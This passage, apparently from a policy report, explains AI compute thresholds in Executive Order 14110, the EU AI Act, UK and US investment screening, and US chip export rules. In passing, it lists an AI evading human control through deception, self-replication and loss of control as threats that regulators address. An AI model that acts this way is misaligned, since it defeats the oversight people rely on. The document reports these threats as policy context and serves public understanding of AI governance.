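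McFaul and Bresnick also found military requests for finished models made by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system with a DeepSeek model that could translate, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. Others wanted DeepSeek models for propaganda, for training people to attack computer networks, and for helping to control groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run a DeepSeek and an Alibaba model in research on infrared and electromagnetic signals. These requests don't prove that the military had working systems, but they fit the route from a civilian developer to the army that BIS described in 2023.

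The chip limit suits this threat best. Training a leading model takes thousands of fast chips, and at that scale smuggling is expensive and using slower chips raises the cost considerably. But the limit came late. In June 2023 the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) cited reporting that 40,000 to 50,000 of the restricted chips were already in China. A company that linked 50,000 A100s and ran them at 40 per cent of full speed could perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, in about 185 days. No Chinese company is known to have had that many in one place, but the estimate shows that an existing stock can remain useful long after a limit takes effect.

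DeepSeek reported using far fewer chips, 2,048 H800s, to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The first version of the rule had not restricted the H800. DeepSeek then published the finished model for anyone to download, so a military unit can use it without buying the chips used to train it.

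## Executive Order 14110: reporting the largest training runs

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 addressed models that Chinese companies might train. But most of the leading models of 2023 came from companies in the United States, and export controls don't stop those companies from buying chips. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which treated those American models as a possible danger too. The order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, but it did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

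### A danger built at home

The order's central term was "dual-use foundation model". According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), this is a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that people can use in many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples:

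- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The attacker could therefore be an amateur, a hacker or the model itself. An amateur or hacker would not need to buy chips or train anything, because they could use a finished model online, download it or steal it. The government could most easily reach the developer. A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

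Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the definition was hard to apply before training. The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data (the letters of DNA, RNA or proteins)
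- any computing cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second

### Scaling laws

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which relate the computing used to train a model to its performance. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and developers call its average error the loss. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows:

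loss ≈ constant × (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is 0.89. This holds only if the developer divides the extra computing sensibly between a larger model and more data. For a language model, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 is used because it takes about two operations per parameter to process a token, and training triples that, as in the earlier estimate for an object detector.

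A lower loss doesn't show what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) notes that practical abilities improve less predictably than loss. During the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, small versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers only as right or wrong. Either way, scaling laws gave officials good reason to expect more from larger models, but officials couldn't use them to predict the size at which a model would start to be useful to someone making a weapon.

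### Where 10^26 came from

Companies and researchers had been proposing compute thresholds for months before the order. Pistillo and colleagues list proposals by OpenAI and Microsoft from May 2023, and one for a national registry of large models from July. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues first posted in July 2023 and revised that November, gives 10^26 as an example of an amount above which a general-purpose model might have dangerous abilities. The paper is a plausible source for the order's figure, but the order does not explain the number, so the link is unproven.

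The paper does explain why somemight choose a number of this size. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no general-purpose model yet had sufficiently dangerous abilities. If tests show that one model lacks them, a model expected to perform worse should lack them too, so a regulator can concentrate on models more capable than those already tested. Pistillo and colleagues put the threshold at about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose 2024 bill used the same number, defended it similarly in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, calling it a way to exclude models already known to be unable to cause critical harm.

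On this reasoning, the threshold depended on how large existing models were. Nobody had worked out how much training a model needs before it can help an amateur with a virus. BIS had set its older limit on computer speed similarly, by looking at the machines on the market. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and objects that people could already use some of the largest models for harm, although none of them reached it.

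The 10^26 threshold was meant for future models. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 by April 2025, and about 30 had passed 10^25. It forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. If officials had left the threshold unchanged, the reporting duty would have gone from covering almost no finished models to covering dozens within a few years.

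### How long a training run takes

A cluster at the order's threshold performs 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. The time it needs for a model at the 10^26 threshold is:

- at full speed: 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days
- at 40 per cent of full speed: 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The owner of such a cluster could train a reportable model within a month, so it made sense to ask about the hardware as well as the models. But a developer could also train a reportable model on a smaller cluster. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). At full speed, those chips perform about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, a sixth of the cluster threshold. At 40 per cent of that speed,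 they would reach 10^26 operations in about 180 days, and the developer would have to report the model but not the cluster.

The order also did not specify the bit length of the numbers used in the operations it counted. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 H100s would reach the cluster threshold if officials counted 8-bit arithmetic. Total processing performance, the measure used in the chip rules, avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length.

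Totals and speeds are also easy to confuse. The model threshold was a total of 10^26 operations, but ABC News described it as 10^26 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take a million clusters of the minimum reportable size.

### What developers had to report

The order required companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
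- who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model), and how they were guarded
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Anyone with a reportable cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These subjects matched the order's threat model fairly well. But the duty covered only tests a company "has conducted", so a company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report.

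Congress had passed no law on such models, so the White House relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president demand information from companies, for example to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS, which already ran such surveys, sent companies a mandatory questionnaire on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS treats the answers as confidential, so no public evidence shows whether they helped officials spot a danger.

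The choice of law affected how officials described the threat. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it first argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers would need such models to stay competitive. It said the government had to know how many companies were developing them, in case it needed "to stimulate development". BIS then argued that models in military products had to be reliable and secure against attack. After these arguments, it turned to foreign adversaries and non-state actors who might use a model to develop weapons. BIS kept the questions about dangerous abilities but now justified them mainly by the defence industry's needs.

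### The September 2024 proposal

The proposal would have replaced the single questionnaire with quarterly reports. Anyone in the United States with a training run above 10^26 operations, or a large enough cluster, would have had to email BIS about it each quarter and list any such activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, to be answered within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

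BIS also proposed raising the cluster threshold's network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It would drop the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by dividing a fast, connected cluster between two buildings. BIS would count each multiply-accumulate step as two operations and use chip speeds "without sparsity", which exclude the gains manufacturers can advertise from skipping multiplications by zero.

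BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work, which is very little for a company that can afford 100,000 chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted a heavier burden. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) wrote that an American developer above the threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

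BIS never put the proposal into force. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, two months before the order behind it was revoked.

### Biological models above 10^23

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because they usually need much less computing. They also pose a different danger from a chatbot that explains laboratory work to an amateur. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some can help design new biological agents, including viruses, though this help would mostly be useful to people who already have laboratory skills.

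In 2024 the research group Epoch AI compared nearly a hundred models with this threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found only one above it, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations

More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. But xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company, which had no duty to report to the US government. They trained it in the first half of 2023 on 768 Nvidia A100s, a chip whose export to China BIS had restricted the previous year.

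American developers soon passed the threshold as well. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3 in June 2024 and said its largest version took about 10^24 operations to train. In February 2025, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. It was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the threshold.

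At least three models have therefore crossed 10^23 operations, but nobody has a complete count. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general language models, but has compute estimates for only a small share of them, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries. Most such tools are probably far below the threshold. RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations to train, about 270 times less than the threshold. Training it took eight V100 chips four weeks and would have cost about $10,000 in 2023, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023).

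The order's omission of small tools matters more because the evidence that the largest models are the most dangerous is weak. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks. Epoch AI considers data a tighter constraint than computing. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect human cells out of its training data, which made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. It was therefore less useful to someone designing such a virus, but this had little to do with the number of operations that the order counted.

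The wording "primarily biological sequence data" could also exclude models trained partly on such data. Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on scientific text, used more than 10^23 operations and learned from some protein and DNA data. Epoch AI points out that it probably fell outside the rule because most of its data was text. A model trained with 10^25 operations could take in every known protein sequence and still fall outside both model thresholds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that developers can easily get around a definition based on the share of biological data, for instance by adding more text.

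It was also unclear who had to report. The order required "companies" to report models, but universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models. In September 2024 BIS proposed a definition of "company" broad enough to include universities and research centres, but left biological models to a separate survey. Only 2.5 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's newer database have a documented risk assessment from before release, and most of the notable models that do are general language models. Mandatory reporting might have shown officials this gap earlier, but only if it had covered much smaller models.

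### Identifying cloud customers

Executive Order 14110 also adapted a control that began with a different threat. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 against foreign hackers who rented American servers for attacks. Hackers could open an account under a false name and move on before investigators traced them, so Trump's order told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers.

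Biden's order extended this approach to AI training. Cloud providers would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. These provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a rule covering both the identity checks and the training reports.

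The identity check suited both threats, because a provider can ask for a customer's identity whether the customer rents one server or thousands. A provider would almost certainly notice someone renting 100,000 chips, but that customer might still hide behind a shell company or a reseller. Chinese companies could also get around the chip controls by renting computing abroad, a gap BIS had left open in 2023. The rule would not have stopped these rentals, but officials could have used it to see how much computing the companies rented.

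The order's interim test for cloud customers was oddly narrow. It covered a training run only if the run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, whereas an American developer had to report if either the model or the cluster was large enough. A foreign customer using a cluster a tenth as fast could run it at full capacity for about 116 days, reach 10^26 operations and stay outside the test. BIS could have corrected this in the final rule, but in early 2025 Pistillo and colleagues described the rule's fate as uncertain.

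### The revocation and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to American AI.

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months and ended just before the first public models crossed 10^26 operations. Trump left his own 2021 order on cloud customers in place, so there was still a legal basis for checking those customers' identities, though no longer for requiring reports on AI training. California and New York later used the 10^26 figure in their laws.

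Screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, a measure that did not depend on counting operations, fared better in Washington. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to turn the design into physical DNA or RNA, which many laboratories buy from specialised companies. Biden's order called for a screening system in which these suppliers compare each purchase with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from participating suppliers.

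Trump renewed the funding condition in Executive Order 14292 in May 2025, and his AI Action Plan repeated it that July, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The plan also called for enforcement, because until then suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Screening can catch a dangerous order whether the design came from a very large model, a $10,000 program or no AI. But the condition applies only to federally funded buyers, so an attacker with private money can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

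## Use tests and compute tests side by side: the EU AI Act and investment rules

The American reporting duty ended with the order that created it, but the European Union put a compute threshold into a statute. The EU AI Act began in 2021 as a law about how people use AI. Legislators added the threshold in late 2023 because the newest models were not designed for any particular use. Officials who screen investments in Britain and the United States also had to choose between testing what a system is for and how much computing went into it.

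### The 2021 draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal dealt mainly with ordinary organisations that use AI on people, such as an employer whose software rejects qualified applicants or a police force that scans every face in a square. Such organisations can buy what they need from many suppliers, so there is no chokepoint. But authorities can inspect and fine both sellers and users inside the EU, so it was practical to regulate the use itself.

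The draft banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. It also banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. High-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit and controlling borders, remained legal, but the seller had to manage the system's risks, keep records and make sure that a person could oversee it. The draft set few or no requirements for most other systems.

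The draft AI Act treated a phone that recognises its owner very differently from a police camera that searches a crowd. BIS struggled to make that distinction in its 2024 proposal on facial recognition. An American exporter can't see how a foreign police force uses a product, but European inspectors can, at least in principle, check how their own police use it.

The draft exempted systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The final Act extends the exemption to defence and national security, which EU countries prefer to handle themselves. A military drone that picks its own targets is outside the Act, however dangerous it is. The exemption covers only exclusive use, so a developer that sells a model to both an army and the public still has to comply with the Act for its civilian business.

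### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

Under the draft Act, a seller's duties depended on the purpose it declared for its product. ChatGPT could write essays, software or legal letters, so it had no single purpose. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on the developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

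The compromise has two levels. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (European Commission, 2025). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's preamble gives examples of these risks, including cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, loss of human control, disinformation and discrimination. The Act therefore covers both organisations that misuse AI on people and models whose abilities are dangerous regardless of their intended use.

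Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can establish that before training, so the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission said in December 2023 that this threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the negotiators set the threshold at about half the compute used for the leading model. Unlike the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, it was meant to include the largest existing models. The Commission doesn't seem to have published any calculation that connects 10^25 operations with a weapon or a cyberattack.

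Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that they will. According to the guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, training a large model "takes considerable planning", including allocating computing power in advance.

### Designation and exemption

The Commission can also designate a model that has not passed 10^25 as having systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under the Act, it must consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, among other things, and must presume a large reach if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use the model.

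A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to avoid the systemic-risk classification by showing that the model, because of its particular characteristics, does not pose such a risk. Under the guidelines, this argument should be based on what the model can do. The Commission may reject it, and a developer whose model it has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Designation matters because the presumption ignores computing power used after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, then uses more computing power when it answers to get an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations. The Commission could still designate that model, but its training compute wouldn't trigger the presumption, so officials would have to notice it some other way.

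### The guidelines and the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the Commission's earlier working paper, put out for comment, suggested a threshold of 10^22.

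The Commission's starting point was a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters display significant generality, which PPC Land mentions in another report. The formula for language models gives an idea of what the two numbers mean for a model of that size:

- 10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) = about 1.7 trillion tokens
- 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) = about 17 trillion tokens

By 2025 developers were training even small models on many trillions of tokens, so 10^22 would have covered a great many of them.

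Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took more than 10^23 operations to train. The same reasoning probably excludes most models that design proteins or DNA. The Act's preamble names biological weapons as a systemic risk, but a specialised biological model can't legally be classed as having systemic risk unless it is also general-purpose. The Act has no separate threshold for models trained on biological data like the one in Executive Order 14110.

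The Commission's guidelines also set out when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a developer. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. This test makes sense for dividing up paperwork, but it fits the threat poorly because training a model to ignore its safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing. Someone who did this to a downloaded model and published the result would normally not become its developer under the guidelines.

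Independent experts delivered a code of practice the same month. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk should run tests and report to the Commission on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code has an accepted way to show it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

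In this arrangement the compute threshold only selects models for attention, and capability tests determine whether they need stronger safeguards. A poor proxy does less damage in that role than in an export rule, where the number itself determines whether a sale needs a licence. A threshold that is too low leads to some unnecessary testing of harmless models, while one that is too high may exempt a dangerous model from legally required testing.

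### Enforcement and amendment by late 2026

The category has grown quickly. The Commission first associated the 10^25 threshold with two models. By April 2025 it covered 30 or so, and the number in late 2026 is probably well above that, though any count rests partly on guesswork because many leading developers don't publish their training figures. Many of the models covered are no longer among the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

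The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, as long as neither the Parliament nor the member states object. Ansari's September 2026 survey still lists 10^25 as the threshold in force.

The European Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, under the timetable EUbusiness reported in 2025. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base enforcement on them.

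The older part of the Act has moved more slowly. The bans have applied since February 2025, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The duties would start by December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Writing standards for dozens of different uses takes longer than choosing a single compute threshold, and the Commission underestimated this drawback of use tests when it drafted the Act in 2021.

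### Britain's three purposes

Britain's rules on company takeovers began with only a use test. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must get approval before taking control of a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas. The duty usually applies when the buyer would hold more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, and a deal completed without approval is void. The threat is that a buyer gains a sensitive technology by owning the company that has it. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes ministers as trying to prevent disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to British defence and intelligence capabilities, and the transfer of capabilities to a potential adversary.

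One of the 17 areas is AI. In the UK government's regulations, in force since January 2022, a company is covered if it does research into AI, or develops or produces something that uses AI, for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The regulations contain no compute test. The first purpose alone covers the small object detectors on Ukrainian drones, face recognition, and a supermarket's stock-counting system. Such a broad definition is tolerable because it leads to a review rather than a ban. The government reviewed 1,220 notifications in all areas in 2025–26 and called in 4.4 per cent of them for closer scrutiny, according to RUSI. It issued nine final orders that year, only one of which blocked a deal.

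The three purposes fit the worries of 2021, and a company that built only a large text model could fall outside them. In July 2025 ministers proposed deleting these purposes in a consultation, the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). The rules would instead cover companies that create an AI system or change its capabilities or speed. They would also cover companies that test AI systems for safety or security, presumably because a buyer could learn from them where other companies' systems are weak. Companies that only use consumer AI in their own offices would no longer have to notify.

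Some respondents asked for thresholds based on computing power, but the changes ministers listed in the UK government's response of March 2026 did not include one. Ministers promised to limit the rule further to companies that create or modify AI systems, leaving out most of those that only use them. By late September 2026, RUSI reported, the changes still needed secondary legislation, so the three purposes remained the law.

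### The American rule on investment abroad

The United States has screened foreign takeovers of American companies for decades. In August 2023 President Biden ordered a control in the other direction, on American investment in Chinese technology. China has plenty of capital, so withholding American money would do little to hold it back. The Treasury Department was at least as concerned about the help that comes with the money. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refers to "intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments", such as management advice and introductions to customers and skilled staff.

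Treasury at first planned to test AI by use alone, covering systems intended exclusively or primarily for sensitive purposes such as military or surveillance work. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it added a compute threshold in its 2024 proposal. An investor could otherwise have backed the developer of a very powerful general model simply because the developer had no military customer yet. The final rule took effect on January 2, 2025, and its compute figures, which Mondaq summarises, stand beside the tests of purpose:

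| What Treasury looks at | Investment prohibited | Investor must notify Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | the system is only for this, or the developer intends it | the system is designed for this among other uses |
| Government intelligence or mass surveillance | the system is only for this, or the developer intends it | the system is designed for this among other uses |
| Cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing, control of robots | – | the developer intends it |
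| Training compute, any data | more than 10^25 operations | more than 10^23 |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | more than 10^24 operations | more than 10^23 |

Meeting any one test is enough, and a prohibition takes precedence over a notification requirement. Investors have 30 days after a deal to notify. They are responsible for what they knew and for what they would have learned from a reasonable inquiry.

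### Three invented systems

Suppose three companies develop the following:

- a detector that finds armoured vehicles in drone video, made only for an army and trained with 10^18 operations
- a text-only assistant for offices, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations
- a DNA model that suggests enzymes for washing powder, with 20 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of DNA, which makes 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^23 operations

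For the American rule, assume the companies are Chinese and an American fund wants to invest in them. For the British rule, they are British and someone wants to buy them. For the AI Act, they want to sell their products in the EU.

| System | US rule in force | UK rule in force | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector | prohibited, because of its military use | buyer must notify, because it identifies objects | exempt as purely military |
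| Office assistant | prohibited, because of its training compute | no duty under the AI definition | presumed to have systemic risk |
| DNA model | fund must notify, because of its training compute | no duty under the AI definition, though the one for synthetic biology may apply | probably not general-purpose |

The American rule is the only one of the three that covers all these systems. It needs both kinds of test to do so, because the detector falls below even the lowest compute threshold by a factor of 100,000, and the assistant would not meet a test of military purpose.

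But the tests of purpose are easy to avoid. If the detector's developer trained it to count lorries in car parks and had no military plans, the American fund could invest freely, and an army could buy the finished product later. The British rule would still apply, because counting lorries requires identifying objects.

The compute tests also miss some important models. Chinese military units have asked for DeepSeek's models. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the amount at which an investment becomes illegal. On this test, an American investment in DeepSeek would have needed only a notification, and the AI Act does not presume that V3 has systemic risk.

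Investors sent Treasury about 100 notifications on chips and AI in the rule's first 21 months. That figure is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because nobody can count the deals that investors dropped or never considered.

### The law of December 2025 and the proposed ban

On December 18, 2025, Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the Act extends the restrictions from China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro's government remained in power, Venezuela. The Act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered. Congress named surveillance and human rights abuses, as well as military modernisation, as reasons for the restrictions. The Act leaves the technical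 details to Treasury, and the law firm Covington (2025) read it as "locking in the core" of the existing rule.

Treasury's proposal of October 22, 2026 goes much further on AI. It would forbid Americans to invest in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's new term for an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal would drop the tests of purpose and compute. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, says the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including robots, self-driving cars and drones. It also covers software agents that carry out tasks for a user, which a company can build on someone else's model with little training of its own.

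The rule would ban investment in all three invented systems and in the lorry counter. The DNA model could fall under two bans, since Treasury also wants to ban investments in much of biotechnology, including bioinformatics tools. The rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, such as purchases of shares on the stock market (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Associated Press).

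Rhodium's explanation is that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. That is a good argument against a fixed number, but it doesn't explain why Treasury would also drop the tests of purpose, since "military use" doesn't go out of date when models improve. A complete ban makes more sense if officials share the worry about military-civil fusion that BIS expressed in 2022, or if they want to slow the whole industry. British ministers also plan to drop their list of purposes and cover nearly every company that builds AI, but a British buyer would still get a decision on each deal.

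The ban would be simple to apply and hard to avoid by relabelling a product. It would also stop American investment in many companies whose products have no plausible military value. Treasury would learn less, because investors would no longer notify it about Chinese AI developers. The public can comment until December 7, 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Until a new rule takes effect, the tests of purpose and the thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 still apply.

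## Chip exports from 2025 to 2026: the Diffusion Rule, the H200 and remote access

While the Treasury Department was restricting American money for Chinese AI, the Commerce Department kept changing its policy on chips. In January 2025 its export-control bureau, BIS, wrote a rule that covered nearly every country but never enforced it. The bureau stopped sales of a fairly slow Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, and in January 2026 opened the way for sales of a much faster one. In November 2026 it turned to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Most of these rules use total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, but each uses it for a different purpose.

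### A licence requirement for the whole world

BIS published the Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), five days before President Biden left office. Earlier chip rules mainly covered sales to China and a few dozen other countries, because BIS thought a hostile army could use even a small number of chips. The Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to any country, because a big enough cluster anywhere could train one of the most advanced models, which someone might then steal or pass on.

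BIS had terrorists in mind as well as states. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. Executive Order 14110 had addressed similar threats by making American developers report their training runs. The Diffusion Rule instead tried to control where in the world such runs could take place.

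Fast chips would need a licence for every destination, with exceptions that depended on the country:

- Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence if they promised not to pass them on or rent out enough of them to train a very large model.
- For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for Macau, officials would go on refusing nearly all applications.
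- Buyers everywhere else, for example in India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, could have chips up to a limit.

BIS set the limits for this last group in TPP. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so they convert easily into chips:

| Limit for countries in the last group | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027, with ordinary licences | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
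| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A government could double its country's limit by giving Washington security assurances. Approved companies from the allied countries could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. Approved American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

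BIS explained how it had chosen the company limits, which it rarely does. It estimated how large a cluster developers would need for each year's most advanced models, and set the limits about 12 months behind those estimates. The limits were therefore meant to preserve a lead rather than keep any particular ability out of reach. A country that put its 50,000 H100s in one place and ran them at 40 per cent of full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If a model trained with that much computation can help a terrorist with a virus, these limits would have delayed the danger by about a year.

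### The first export control on model weights

The same rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Officials would by default deny applications to export these weights to companies from outside the allied group. The entry also applied to models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American export rules.

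BIS was worried about theft. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and block users who make them, but someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and copy the file freely. A terrorist group that stole the weights once might have the model's abilities permanently. BIS put no new restrictions on ordinary use over the internet, so 4E091 did not address an amateur who persuades a chatbot to help.

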